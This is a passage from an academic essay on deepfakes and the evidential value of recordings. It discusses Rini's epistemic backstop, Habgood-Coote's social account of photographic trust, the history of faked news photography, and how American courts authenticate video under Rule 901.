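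Greco's condition is more useful here because staged and mislabelled videos were already close possibilities long before generators existed. If one close possibility of error were enough to rule out knowledge from video, that knowledge would already have been lost, and generators would have made no difference. The verdict about Henry is also less secure than philosophers once assumed. Matthews cites several studies in which some people were willing to say Henry knows, and predicts that fewer will say so about realistic cases with deepfakes.

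Even for those who accept the verdict, it matters where the façades are. Harris imagines a billionaire who fills inaccessible underground bunkers with fake barns, which doesn't affect anyone's knowledge of the barns above ground. The borders of physical surroundings are unclear, and those of online ones are even harder to define, but the channel through which a video arrives is often a reasonable guide. A clerk who gets the traffic camera's file from the council is using a channel with very few fakes. If a stranger sends her a pixel-for-pixel identical copy, that video comes from the mixed group, and on the example's figures the accident is slightly more likely not to have happened.

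## The view that recordings keep testimony honest

Most of the claims in the insurer's files come with no video. The clerk has only what people say, such as the van driver's account of where the van was. Rini argues that recordings improve accounts like this too, because a driver who knows that a doorbell camera may have filmed the street has a reason to tell the truth. She calls this role of recordings the epistemic backstop. If she is right, convincing fakes can do damage even when nobody produces a video.

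### Correction afterwards, deterrence beforehand

Rini starts with how testimony works without cameras. Anyone who tells other people something implies that they are sincere and that they know what they are talking about. A speaker who keeps failing on either count gets a reputation as a liar or an idiot, and fear of that reputation makes even people with bad motives careful. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, chose the second label in 2019, when he admitted to Congress that he had passed on falsehoods for Trump. A congressman pointed out that Cohen had called Trump a cheat and asked what he would call himself, and Cohen answered, "A fool."

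Reputation only keeps speakers honest if listeners sometimes find out that they were misled, and recordings help them do so. Rini calls it acute correction when someone gives a false account and a recording then exposes it. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexually harassing her during an interview. He denied it, and she released audio she had recorded on her phone. Fukuda conceded that the voice perhaps sounded like his, but said he couldn't tell because he only heard his own voice through his body. The public didn't believe him, and he soon resigned.

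The other role, passive regulation, needs no actual recording, because people speak more carefully when one might exist. After Trump fired the FBI director James Comey in 2017, and Comey alleged retaliation, Trump tweeted that Comey had "better hope" there were no tapes of their conversations. A month later Trump admitted that he had made none. Rini thinks the threat backfired because it reminded people that Comey had always had a strong reason to tell the truth, since he surely knew about Richard Nixon's secret recording system in the Oval Office.

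Rini thinks this deterrent role is the more important one. Cavedon-Taylor's *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, also distinguishes it from the corrective role. The two can fail separately, because correction requires a recording and an audience that accepts it, while deterrence requires only that speakers expect there might be both.

### Why the recording has to be independent

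The Fukuda dispute began as the reporter's word against the official's. The audio settled it because in 2018 hardly anyone thought a reporter could have fabricated it. If people could have accepted the audio only on her assurance that she had not made it with a voice generator, they would have had to trust her already, and the audio would have added little to her accusation.

Rini fears this demotion of recordings to mere testimony. A recording that somebody must vouch for is one more statement in the dispute, so it can contradict the other statements but not correct them. It also gives speakers less reason to be careful. Richard Moran, whom Cavedon-Taylor quotes, remarked that a photograph, unlike an assertion, keeps all its value as evidence even if the photographer turns out not to be presenting it as a true record. That no longer holds for a file of unknown origin, which is worthless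 as evidence of the event if the person who supplied it says they generated it from a typed prompt.

Harris holds that a video's force always depended partly on its source, and calls it an oversimplification to say that video has fallen from perception to testimony. Cavedon-Taylor reports a related objection from Joshua Habgood-Coote, that viewers have always relied on a group of people who follow shared norms. Harris and Habgood-Coote are right that video's value as evidence never came entirely from the video itself. But listeners could accept the Fukuda audio with much less trust in the reporter's character than they would need today, and Rini's argument requires only that difference of degree.

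She does go too far in suggesting that recordings could become no more authoritative than paintings. Someone who vouches that a file came from a doorbell camera has not vouched for everything in it. If the baker hands over the footage and swears that the van was blue, but the footage shows a red van, we can use it to correct the baker's account. We could hardly use a painting to correct its painter's account in that way.

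It also matters who vouches for a recording. Nixon's own equipment made the tape that ruined him, and he surrendered it only after long legal resistance. The defence Rini imagines for him, blaming voice-cloning software, would be strange because the evidence came from his own archive. A recording stays independent if it comes from a neutral party or from the person it hurts, but it loses most of that independence if only the accuser has it, as in Fukuda's case.

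### The backstop crisis

Rini uses "backstop crisis" to mean a public moment when a recording seems about to settle something, but the possibility that it is fake undermines it. She imagines a politician who says something offensive on a video call to a television programme. The politician's staff say the speaker was an actor using real-time face-swapping software. Experts argue for weeks over a lip movement or half a blink, and people end up believing whichever side they already liked.

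Her argument depends little on whether the staff were lying. Viewers have seen that someone can reasonably challenge an apparently authoritative recording, and they will wonder about the next one. Speakers have also learned that they can cry "deepfake" if a recording goes against them. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Rini worries about what people do as well as what they say, since they may behave worse if they expect to be able to disavow the footage.

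Something similar happened in Gabon before Rini's paper came out. Late in 2018 President Ali Bongo, whom nobody had seen in public since a stroke months earlier, appeared in a video that some opponents called machine-generated. He later reappeared, and the video was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup. A denial can also have procedural value in court even if the judges reject it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article on the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who, confronted with a video of an unlawful order, replies that someone cloned the audio.

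One objection is that people have lived with Photoshop for decades, and with retouched photographs for much longer, without any such collapse. Rini replies that people could check photographs against video. When a picture from 2019 appeared to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist looked for the video and found it only slightly less odd. Rini doubts that people can check video against anything in the same way.

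She also points out that recordings can be more convincing when they surface quickly. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that no camera at the event had captured it, and reporters then found two videos from different angles. The videos were persuasive because nobody could have faked two matching ones so quickly. Generators have since made that assumption much less safe.

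### A claim about speakers, not about the average video

Fallis's measure concerns what a viewer can learn from a video. Rini's claim concerns what a speaker expects to get away with. Suppose the van driver would gain G from a false statement and lose S if a recording exposed it. Let r be the probability that a genuine recording surfaces, and a the probability that people then accept it. Leaving conscience aside, the driver has reason to tell the truth when

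r × a × S > G

For illustration, suppose r = 0.2 and S = 10G. If the driver expects people to accept a recording nine times in ten, his expected loss from lying is 1.8G, and he is better off telling the truth. If he expects them to accept it only four times in ten, the loss falls to 0.8G and he is better off lying.

This can happen without anyone faking a video of the accident or sending the insurer any fakes. One notorious dispute on the news could lower the driver's estimate of *a*. By contrast, a flood of fake cat videos would make the average video less reliable without giving the driver any new excuse. On Fallis's measure, claims without a video barely changed, but if Rini is right, the evidence in those claims gets weaker too, because the driver's word is less reliable.

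The formula also suggests that a risk of exposure is enough to deter. With r at 0.2, the driver expects a recording to surface only one time in five, and is still deterred. Deterrence can therefore survive some loss of trust in recordings. On these figures it holds until a drops to one half, or to a quarter if extra cameras double r. Rini's claim that speakers "no longer need worry" about genuine recordings once people can convincingly dismiss them would follow only if a were close to zero. It seems to be well above that, since Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, report that dismissing a video as a deepfake is less believable than disputing a written report.

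### Whether the penalty does the work

Sorell doubts that the chance of being recorded makes people in general more honest. He imagines Adam, who leaves a voicemail from a bar saying that he is hard at work in the office. If the message is for a casual acquaintance, being recorded hardly restrains him. Later a CCTV camera films Adam walking drunkenly to his car, and the police stop him. He may well admit that he has been drinking, but Sorell thinks the decisive pressure comes from police powers and the penalty for drunk driving. Sorell concludes that recordings have a special relation to disputed testimony, not to testimony in general.

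In the formula, S is tiny for Adam's acquaintance and large for the police. Sorell is right that S matters, but it is multiplied by r and a, so a heavy penalty does not deter someone who is sure of escaping it. The police can also give Adam a breath test, so his case is least informative about situations where a recording is the only check. Rini can also reply that people seldom know in advance which of their statements someone will dispute. A passer-by chatting about the van on Tuesday doesn't know that an insurer will call in a month.

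### How often recordings settled anything

The evidence for acute correction is a handful of cases that are famous because the recording mattered. Rini doesn't count the disputes in which a recording existed and changed no minds. By her own account, she only suspects that false testimony has declined since recorders became widespread.

Even the famous cases are mixed. Abraham Zapruder's film of the Kennedy assassination let investigators check the conflicting memories of thousands of eyewitnesses. But Rini mentions a theory by the journalist Max Holland that the film also misled investigators. In his account, they assumed it covered all three shots, when the first came before Zapruder started his camera, and conspiracy theorists seized on the resulting inconsistencies.

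Sorell's main counterexample is the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. People around the world watched it live, which he considers better evidence than a recording, but senior politicians and millions of voters have denied it or explained it away. He also points out that in 1974 American newspapers and broadcasters mostly agreed on the facts about Nixon, and most of the public followed their coverage. Audiences have since split up, which makes a recording less likely to settle a national argument and a backstop crisis less likely to affect everybody at once.

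The Capitol case is less damaging to Rini than it looks. One popular false account, which Sorell mentions, blames left-wing extremists for the attack. People who believe it accept that a crowd stormed the building but dispute who was in it. The footage limited what they could plausibly say, and prosecutors used recordings as corroboration in the criminal cases. If the public could have dismissed the footage as generated, people could have plausibly told a wider range of stories about the attack.

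When a large public watches a video, each viewer also knows that the others can see it. *Deepfakes, Public Announcements, and Political Mobilization* (Hyska 2026) points out that Rini's and Fallis's accounts both leave this out. It may help explain Nixon's fall. His defenders heard the tape and knew everyone else had access to it too, so it became hard for any of them to keep up the old story in public. If viewers suspect that half the audience thinks a recording is fake, that effect weakens even among viewers who believe the recording is real.

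### Matters no camera was likely to catch

Rini accepts that most people do not expect to be recorded at home, and that the backstop may support only testimony about public events. Her own example does not fit that limit well, because Fukuda was talking to one reporter. Sorell's example does not fit it well either, because the actress Ambra Battilana Gutierrez recorded the film producer Harvey Weinstein with a hidden microphone. Whether somebody present had a reason to record is a better test than whether the event was public.

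Much important testimony concerns things no device records, such as what a driver intended or what an official knew. Recordings could still help indirectly. If they expose a person's lies about filmed events, listeners can be warier of what that person says about everything else. This follows from Rini's own account of reputation, but it works only where listeners know the speaker's history. It helps little with strangers, whose testimony she most fears people will stop having reason to trust.

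Politicians are among the most recorded people alive, so they are a hard test of the idea that recording deters lies. *Deepfakes and Democracy* (Cavedon-Taylor, 2025) describes a political world full of spin, broken promises and outright lies, which constant filming has evidently not prevented. The likeliest reply is that cameras deter only lies about what a person said or did on camera, and have never done much to prevent broken promises or false statistics. Cavedon-Taylor himself values this limited deterrent, since he calls recordings the central means of holding politicians to their past words.

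He uses the same bleak account to explain why deepfakes have not disrupted elections in the way many people predicted. He thinks voters already discount most of what they hear, so one more kind of falsehood makes little difference. He counts this lack of disruption as evidence against Rini, and takes her phrase "slow-boiling" to mean that she expects the technology to improve. He replies that cloned voices can already deceive people who know the speaker, as when fraudsters imitated a chief executive and got an employee of a British energy firm to transfer money.

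This is a good objection to anyone who predicted that fakes would swing elections. It is weaker against Rini, who says her main worry is not that fakes will trick people. She predicts that honest habits will decay slowly after a series of public crises, and election results would not reveal that decay. But she did give a time frame in 2020, when she asked readers to think five or perhaps ten years ahead, and more than half of that period has passed. Neither she nor her critics offer a measure of whether people now give false testimony more often.

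Rini thinks it was reasonable to trust recordings and that losing them as a backstop would do harm in any case, though some of her early audiences suggested the loss might be healthy because people should never have trusted recordings so much. Nobody alive in a rich country has practice in judging testimony without recordings in the background, and people might become too credulous or too suspicious. *Pyrite or Panic?* (Wilde 2025) proposes replacing digital backstops with improved institutional ones. That could work for the insurer, who can ask the council for its footage. In an example Rini credits to Daniel Saunders, Black Americans' phone videos of police violence confronted a public that had not believed their word. Wilde's proposal is less promising for them, because they would again need an institution to believe them first.

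## The view that trust in pictures rests on social practice

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), Joshua Habgood-Coote argues that viewers of recordings have always relied on the many people who design cameras, operate them, edit the results and publish them, and who mostly follow rules about how to do so. He therefore rejects Rini's assumption that, before deepfakes, a viewer could learn from a recording without relying on anybody. On his account, a convincing fake breaks these existing rules in a new way.

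Habgood-Coote argues against what he calls the epistemic apocalypse narrative, which he found in journalism, law and philosophy from about 2018. According to this narrative, deepfakes are unprecedented, they will do terrible damage to how people come to know things, and the remedy is better technology. He thinks the damage and the novelty are both overstated, and that purely technical remedies miss the problem, which is how people manage the making and sharing of pictures.

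### Relying on a practice

A person should believe a thermometer's reading only if the people at the factory calibrated it and nobody has since damaged it, even though the person isn't taking anyone's word for the temperature. The philosopher Sandy Goldberg, whom Habgood-Coote follows, calls this diffuse epistemic dependence. A listener who believes testimony depends on one speaker and can blame that speaker if it is false. The user of an instrument depends on everyone who makes, operates and maintains such instruments, and is entitled to expect them to follow the norms of their work. Beliefs based on the instrument are justified if those people follow the norms and unjustified, even when true, if they don't.

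Habgood-Coote treats the camera as another such instrument, so he doesn't have to choose between saying that viewers perceive the scene and saying that they take the photographer's word for it. A viewer can learn from a photograph about a stranger the photographer never noticed, but relies on nobody having pasted the stranger in. Dominic Lopes had already used this idea in 2016 to explain why digital editing had not ruined photography's credibility. Editing is easy, Lopes wrote, but where people use photographs to find things out, manipulation "is unprofessional, and is punished".

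The practice can also fail when nobody means to deceive. Until the 1980s, manufacturers set up colour film and its processing to suit white skin, and printers matched their colours to reference cards showing pale women. Photographs of people with dark skin showed the wrong skin tone and often hid their faces in shadow. This case fits Abell's suggestion that cameras are accurate because manufacturers thought customers wanted accuracy, if the customers they had in mind were white.

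If viewers' trust in videos rests on a social practice, deepfakes make videos weaker evidence but not a different kind of evidence. People already break the practice's norms by cutting videos misleadingly, changing their speed and giving them false captions. Goldberg doesn't say what happens when people follow the norms only some of the time. Habgood-Coote proposes that viewers keep some important justification for trusting videos as long as the violations are not catastrophic. He answers the objection that deepfakes are catastrophic by arguing that faking was once so common that the same reasoning would discredit recordings in general. Much of his case therefore depends on the history of faking.

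### How American news photographers gave up faking

In 1869 the photographer William Mumler faced fraud charges for selling portraits, made by multiple exposure, in which dead relatives hovered behind the sitter. "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" asked the New York *World*. Two years later the Parisian portraitist Eugène Appert illustrated the crimes of the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that the French army had just crushed. He photographed the real streets, posed actors separately, replaced their heads with those of Communards and painted over the joins. He labelled the composites with dates and names and sold them widely. Evidence about who believed them is limited. Habgood-Coote thinks a public that knew little of such tricks probably took them seriously, and a historian in the 1930s still thought they were unaltered photographs of staged scenes.

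The best-documented change came in the American press. *I believe in faking* (Tucher, 2017) traces it through the trade journals of the time. In the 1880s reporters cheerfully used "fake" for colourful details they had made up. They had largely disowned the word by the late 1890s, just as photographers were adopting it for retouching. "Everybody 'fakes,'" a photography editor wrote in 1898, and a speaker who defended the practice to the Photographers' Association of America in 1902 reportedly delighted the audience.

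Newspaper photographers, by contrast, opposed faking. They were competing with sketch artists, who could draw a rhinoceros without going to see one, and their selling point was that they had been there. One crawled into a drain for a picture, and another carried all his equipment up a cable of the Brooklyn Bridge. Trade journals helped by exposing fakes, such as a newspaper's photograph of a fire in the wrong city. Another paper had paid a young woman ten dollars to hang by the neck for a few seconds to illustrate a suicide. "Faker" became an insult, and refusing to fake became part of being a news photographer.

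Habgood-Coote's essay for Cardiff University, *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), calls the illustrated newspapers of the 1880s and 1890s perhaps the best historical model for the scenario people now fear. He notes that the outcome was a profession with norms rather than a public that distrusted photographs. But by Tucher's account, photographs were nearly absent from the mass daily press in those decades and many readers preferred engravings, so readers had little trust in news photographs to lose. The episode is good evidence that norms can build trust, but weaker evidence that existing trust would survive a large number of fakes. Lighter cameras, faster shutters and picture syndicates also helped build trust in news photographs.

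### The New York *Evening Graphic*

The publisher Bernarr Macfadden launched the *Evening Graphic* newspaper in 1924. Its speciality was the "composograph", a staged photograph of models with the faces of people in the news pasted on. In 1925 the heir Leonard Rhinelander tried to annul his marriage, claiming that his wife had hidden her Black ancestry. Her lawyer had her partly undress before the jury, with no cameras allowed. According to American Heritage's *The Rhinelander Trial*, the paper photographed a bare-backed model in a mock-up of the jury room, added the heads of the judge, jury, lawyers and husband, and sold 100,000 extra copies.

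Later composographs showed the film star Rudolph Valentino's operation in 1926 and, after his death, his meeting with the tenor Enrico Caruso in the afterlife. The caption to the afterlife picture credited a psychic's description. American Heritage's *What do you do if there’s no photographer around* (1982) reports that the assistant art director, Harry Grogin, merged up to twenty photographs into one picture.

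Few readers can have mistaken the afterlife scene for a recording. The journalism researcher Bob Stepno recounts in *The Evening Graphic's Tabloid Reality* that the editors labelled such pictures composographs, and that their photo editor later insisted they had wanted to catch the public's attention, not deceive it. Habgood-Coote therefore goes too far in describing the newspaper as presenting composites as genuine, although the courtroom scene might have fooled someone glancing at a newsstand.

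Nobody needed to expose the composographs. In the trade press of the 1920s, Stepno found more outrage about nudity and bedroom scenes than about manipulation. The penalty came from advertisers, who stayed wary of the paper even as its circulation rose to 350,000. The paper renounced composites in a late bid for respectability, then went bankrupt in 1932. Stepno thinks the public's habit of believing photographs became firmly established only in the 1930s, with picture magazines such as *Life* and candid 35mm photography.

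The *Graphic* is a clear precedent for one use of deepfakes, since it put real people's faces into sexual scenes to sell copies. It also profited for years from breaking a norm that news photographers had already adopted.

### A composite in a Senate race

A fake from Maryland in 1950 came closer to what people now fear. Supporters of John Marshall Butler, the Republican candidate for the US Senate, distributed a tabloid with a picture of his opponent, Senator Millard Tydings, listening attentively to the Communist leader Earl Browder. The two men had met at a Senate hearing that year, but no photograph showed them close enough together to suit the tabloid's makers, so an assistant managing editor at the *Washington Times-Herald* had a 1950 photograph of Browder reversed and joined to a 1938 photograph of Tydings listening to election returns.

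The caption called the picture a composite, but the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration concluded in *Maryland Senatorial Election of 1950* (1951) that a viewer's immediate impression would be of an actual photograph. Campaign workers and contractors distributed 303,206 copies of the tabloid. Tydings, who answered it in the press and on the radio on the eve of the vote, lost by 43,111 votes. American Heritage attributes his defeat to the fake. The committee was more cautious, finding that the tabloid as a whole had some effect but that other factors, including a sales tax and a national Republican trend, also mattered.

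Senators then took sworn testimony from 49 witnesses at public hearings. The newspaper's staff explained how and why they had made the picture. The group named as publisher, Young Democrats for Butler, was a front whose chairman had not seen the tabloid before it went out. Butler kept his seat because the Senate had no rule against such conduct. But the committee proposed a ban on composites that misrepresent candidates, including voice recordings and films, and noted that Maryland had taken the lead with its own election law.

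### Remedies other than software

Habgood-Coote uses the word "technochauvinism" for the habit of recasting social problems as technical ones, overrating what machines can do and overlooking the people who run them. Someone with this habit responds to a convincing fake by asking for a better detector. Habgood-Coote would rather ask who makes fakes, who profits from them and who passes them on. His suggestions include removing the financial incentives for deepfake pornography, banning the forums where makers share their methods, and taking down the open-source tools. He also hopes that "deepfake" could become a term of contempt, as "faker" did.

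He thinks the worst harms often involve no deception. A viewer who knows that a pornographic video of an actress is fake still receives its message that women are interchangeable, and even a perfect detector wouldn't prevent that. This is a good reason to care about deepfakes, but it doesn't help an insurer decide which video of an accident to believe.

### Cheap, quick and anonymous fakes

The Maryland fake left evidence that could be traced. The tabloids weighed about 12,000 pounds, the newspaper billed $1,440 for them, and a Baltimore printer had to rent a truck to collect them. Older fakers needed skill and time, and many worked for an institution that people could question, boycott or prosecute. Today one person can generate a similar picture in a minute and post it from an account without a real name.

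Let B be what a forger gains from a fake, c the cost of making and distributing it, q the probability that somebody identifies the forger, and L what the forger then loses. Leaving conscience aside, forging pays when

B > c + q × L

For illustration, an editor who would lose a career worth $100,000 and has a 90 per cent chance of being identified faces an expected penalty of $90,000. For an anonymous forger with the same amount to lose but a one-in-a-thousand chance of being identified, the expected penalty is $100. For a forger who risks only a disposable account, it is close to nothing. Norms that work by punishing the maker therefore lose most of their force, and exposing one fake does little to discourage the next.

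In 2023 Habgood-Coote could argue that convincing deepfakes were hard to make. The best ones relied on skilled impersonators, and the 2022 fake videos of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin were crude. Generators have since improved so much that this argument no longer holds. Taking down open-source tools is also less promising now, because anyone who has already downloaded a model can keep running it. The poor quality of fakes was part of his reason for thinking the harm was overstated, but his account of how people learn from recordings doesn't depend on it.

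A fake can now reach a viewer without passing through any practice that might stop it. In Justice Everywhere's *The First Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice*, a philosopher who specializes in social epistemology describes believing two political fakes on social media in late 2025, one of them an apparent photograph of Donald Trump using a walker. The philosopher learned they were fake only by chance.

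### Norms for people outside any profession

Amateurs can enforce norms too. In 2014 Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to call out Twitter accounts whose owners were pretending to be Black. Habgood-Coote offers this as a precedent for policing fakes without relying on professionals or detection tools. But members of the community could recognise those accounts as fake from their posting histories and way of talking, and a single picture from a new account gives them much less evidence.

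The news photographers of 1900 also benefited from their rule, because it set them apart from studio artists and won them work. A stranger with an image generator has no such professional status to gain or lose. Tucher observes that many amateurs treat both manipulating photos and catching others doing it as a game. A norm for everyone would have to forbid passing off generated pictures as recordings, since it could hardly forbid making a joke picture of sharks in a flooded street. But the person who passes the picture off as real may be the tenth to share it, long after the context that showed it was a joke has been lost.

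Even professionals disagree about how much processing is acceptable. World Press Photo, which runs a leading international competition, disqualified 20 per cent of its finalists in 2015, mostly for excessive processing. It then published a detailed code of ethics, but still disqualified 16 per cent the next year.

A better defense of the social view is that readers can limit their trust to sources inside a practice that punishes faking, such as a newspaper that checks what it prints. The maker of an anonymous fake then gains little, however easy it was to produce. In the terms above, this norm lowers B even when it cannot raise q or L. Harris's advice to judge footage by its source is much the same policy.

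This policy could work even if no one can spot a fake by eye, but it depends on readers trusting the right sources. Harris concedes that people often withhold trust or misplace it, and an article in Tech Policy Press argues that the institutions people would have to rely on are losing legitimacy. The policy is also awkward for Habgood-Coote because it requires established news organisations to deserve more trust than he thinks they do now. He regards much distrust of the media as justified and criticises other writers for merely defending those organisations.

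### The witness with no newsroom behind her

The passer-by who photographed the van does not belong to any such practice. If she posts her picture under a made-up name, readers who follow this policy should give it little weight, even though it is a good recording. She must find an editor or an official willing to examine the file, ask where she stood and look for other witnesses before she can be believed. A phone that cryptographically signs its pictures might make some of this unnecessary.

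A bystander who films a large event will probably be able to get her footage verified, because other people filmed it too and reporters are looking for footage. An editor may not take the time to check a video of a small accident, particularly now that newspapers have cut staff photographers and rely on the public's phones. The problem is worst when a recording is evidence against the institution that could vouch for it, as with bystanders' videos of police violence. Since Habgood-Coote wants more attention to the harms that marginalised groups suffer, this is a serious problem by his own standards.

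### What the causal and social accounts can both accept

The rule that news photographers adopted was itself about causation, because they promised not to add by hand what the lens had not registered. That promise gave people a reason to trust a photograph only because a camera's picture depends on the scene, so no code of conduct could give them the same reason to trust a generated picture of the van.

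Defenders of the causal account can accept that this dependence is fragile and that viewers cannot see it in a file. Engineers decide how much of it a camera preserves, and editors decide how much of it remains in the published picture. Cohen and Meskin already held that viewers must recognise a photograph as an informative kind of picture, and a practice with well-enforced rules helps keep that kind recognisable.

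The two accounts still disagree about the passer-by's photograph when nobody vouches for it. On the causal account, it still carries information about the van. On Goldberg's account, if the practice it comes from has broken down, nobody is justified in simply believing it, even though the belief is true. On either account, the insurer's clerk has to find out whether the file came from a phone on that street and what anyone did to it afterwards.

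## The view that existing court rules are enough

In American law, authentication means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. Judges have dealt with the authentication of photographs since the 1850s, and several legal scholars think the resulting rules are adequate for generated recordings without changes. As part of their argument, they point out that for decades many judges trusted photographs less than the public did.

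### How photographs came into American courts

Early courts disagreed about what a photograph was. *Ocular Proof* (Carter, 2010) reports that in 1859 the US Supreme Court used photographs of seals and signatures to conclude that a land grant was a forgery, and that nobody objected to them. A few years later, in a dispute over a will worth more than $2 million, a lawyer dismissed the other side's photographs as "hearsay of the sun" because the court could not find out how they were made. A legal journal replied in 1869 that hearsay is unreliable because a witness may misreport what somebody said, whereas a camera repeats its subject "syllable for syllable". In 1882 the Supreme Court of Georgia approved showing a jury a photograph of a murdered man's throat. Its opinion, quoted in Mnookin's *Photographs furnish evidence*, called the sun an impartial and truthful witness and the photograph a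 "dumb witness".

New York's highest court had taken the opposite view a year earlier, in *Cowley v. People*. It held that photographs "do not differ in kind of proof from the pictures of a painter", since both depend on the maker's skill, and it required other testimony to show that the picture was a correct likeness. Most courts came to agree. A witness would swear that the photograph fairly showed what she remembered, and the court would treat it as an illustration of her testimony, like a map or a diagram. Lawyers call this the pictorial testimony theory.

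The standard history of this choice is *The Image of Truth* (1998) by the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin. In her account, judges worried that a picture everybody took to be accurate would take over the jury's job, and they disliked evidence that seemed to prove itself without a witness. They already had rules for diagrams, so treating a photograph as a sort of diagram gave the new technology a precedent and kept spoken testimony at the centre of the trial. John Henry Wigmore, whose 1904 treatise shaped American evidence law, wrote that such a picture is "somebody's testimony, – or it is nothing".

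The witness can be anyone who knows the subject, not just the photographer, as Mnookin explains in *Photographic Evidence*, so the baker could authenticate the passer-by's picture of the van without knowing who took it. Diamantis and colleagues point out that the theory treats candid and staged photographs alike, since each only illustrates what the witness says. In principle, a generated picture could also illustrate testimony, if the witness admitted that it was generated.

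In Cavedon-Taylor's terms, the courts had treated photographs like paintings, as a source of testimonial knowledge. The law professor Edward Cheng (2026), in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, says this was backwards, since people believed the witness because of the photograph. He is right about how jurors must have used such pictures. If the baker remembers a van but not its colour, the jury still learns from her photograph alone that it was red.

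### Cameras nobody was watching

Surveillance cameras made the theory unworkable in some cases. In *United States v. Taylor* (1976), a bank's camera started only after the robbers had locked the staff in the vault, so no employee could say that the film matched what they had seen. Government witnesses who had not been at the robbery testified instead about how the film was loaded, what triggered the camera, how soon the film was removed, who had kept it and how it was developed. The appeals court accepted this. Under the silent witness theory, a recording can count as evidence in its own right if a reliable process is shown to have produced it.

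This is close to the causal account. The government's witnesses gave the jury reason to think that different robbers would have left different faces on the film, whatever anyone at the bank believed. They also gave the jury grounds for placing the picture in an informative category, which Cohen and Meskin thought a viewer needs. But the jury still had to believe the people who had handled the film. Under the silent witness theory, witnesses still testify, but about the equipment and its custody rather than the event. Diamantis and colleagues complain that courts using the theory often fail to ask whether anyone altered the recording afterwards.

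### A doorbell clip under Rule 901

Both theories now operate under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern federal trials and which most states have adopted. Under Rule 901(a), the party offering an item needs evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party says it is. Daniel Capra, the reporter to the committee that proposes changes to the rules, calls this a mild standard in *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine, so she may admit a video that she thinks is probably fake.

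Suppose the bakery is in the United States, and the cyclist sues the delivery company in federal court. The cyclist's lawyer offers a clip from a doorbell camera across the street.

The lawyer first has to lay a foundation. If the householder saw the accident, she can testify that the clip shows what she saw, which is the first method in Rule 901(b). If she was at work, the lawyer can use Rule 901(b)(9), which covers a process or system that produces an accurate result. The householder then explains that movement triggers the camera, that it uploads each clip to the manufacturer's server, and that she downloaded this one the same evening. Since 2017, a knowledgeable person at the manufacturer has been able to provide a certificate instead of testifying in court. Rule 901(b)(4) lets the lawyer add supporting circumstances, such as a delivery to the bakery that appears in both the clip and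 the baker's records.

The company's objection that anybody could have generated the clip will probably fail on its own. Capra reports that courts have refused to act on the bare claim that somebody hacked an account, because a party can always say so, and he thinks they should treat a bare claim of fakery the same way. The company would do better with a location log showing that the van was four miles away at ten past nine. The judge would then look harder at the clip's origin, but she would apply the same test, and a reasonable jury could still believe the householder. The company could also argue that the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the clip's value as evidence, though that objection is better suited to disturbing images, such as pictures of wounds, than to a clip involving a bicycle.

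The judge probably admits the clip, and the jurors see it along with the location log. The company's lawyer asks the householder whether she knows the cyclist and who else has her password. An expert may testify about the file. The jurors can then give the clip full weight, some weight or none, because the judge has not ruled that it is genuine.

Capra argues that courts can leave so much to the jury because an item the jurors reject "just drops from the case" and does no real damage. Scholars who want stricter rules doubt this because, Cheng reports, they worry that people who have watched a convincing fake have trouble disregarding it.

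In 2014 the committee considered special rules for emails, texts and social media posts and decided against them. It found the existing methods flexible enough, expected new ones to overlap with them, and worried that a list of factors might lead judges to weigh every factor equally. A new rule also takes at least three years, by which time the technology may have disappeared, which Capra called "the MySpace problem". He thinks the 2014 decision was prudent but does not think it settles how to handle deepfakes, and by late 2024 committee members favoured drafting a deepfake rule to hold in reserve. Capra warns that many deepfakes will probably meet the low standard in the present rules, and that blanket claims of forgery may force judges to hold a hearing on nearly every video.

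The lawyer Riana Pfefferkorn, whose work Capra summarises, argues for keeping the existing rules. Courts have handled doctored photographs for generations, and she thinks the mere possibility of manipulation no more justifies a high bar now than it did 150 years ago. However, she expects authentication to cost more because more cases will need an expert.

### Base rates of trust

Cheng offers a theoretical basis for this position. People assessing evidence start with a rough idea of how often that kind of evidence is genuine, which he calls a base rate. The base rate depends on how common forgery is, which depends partly on how hard it is to forge. People accept banknotes without much thought because security features, criminal penalties and police work keep counterfeits rare. They are warier of what a witness says because lying is easy.

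Base rates also change. A handwritten note is now harder to forge than a typed one, but the reverse was probably true when printing equipment was expensive and a printed letterhead was good evidence of where a letter came from. Cheng expects a similar change for recordings. If anyone can make a passable fake, people will stop presuming that video is reliable and will trust a video only as far as they trust its source, such as the witness who presents it. Cheng calls it a great irony that Wigmore's view of pictures, which cameras had made obsolete, would then be correct. He also allows for milder outcomes, in which detection or signed files preserve some trust in the medium itself.

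By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the doorbell clip is genuine are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the householder's testimony. Suppose that 99 per cent of clips offered in such cases used to be genuine and that 60 per cent are now. One juror trusts the householder and puts the ratio at 18, while another suspects her of helping a friend and puts it at 1.5. All these figures are illustrative.

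| Juror's view of the witness | Chance the clip is genuine, old base rate | Chance the clip is genuine, new base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy (ratio 18) | 99.9% | 96% |
| Doubtful (ratio 1.5) | 99.3% | 69% |
| No witness (ratio 1) | 99% | 60% |

Who presented the clip hardly mattered at the old base rate, but at the new one a good witness raises the figure from 60 per cent to 96, while a doubtful one barely changes it. Cheng's point is that none of this requires a change to Rule 901, because the same wording requires better foundations as fakes become common. Diamantis and colleagues make a similar observation about a recorded confession. Jurors could once authenticate it by comparing the voice with the defendant's, but voice generators make that comparison nearly worthless.

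### Undetectable fakes and ordinary liars

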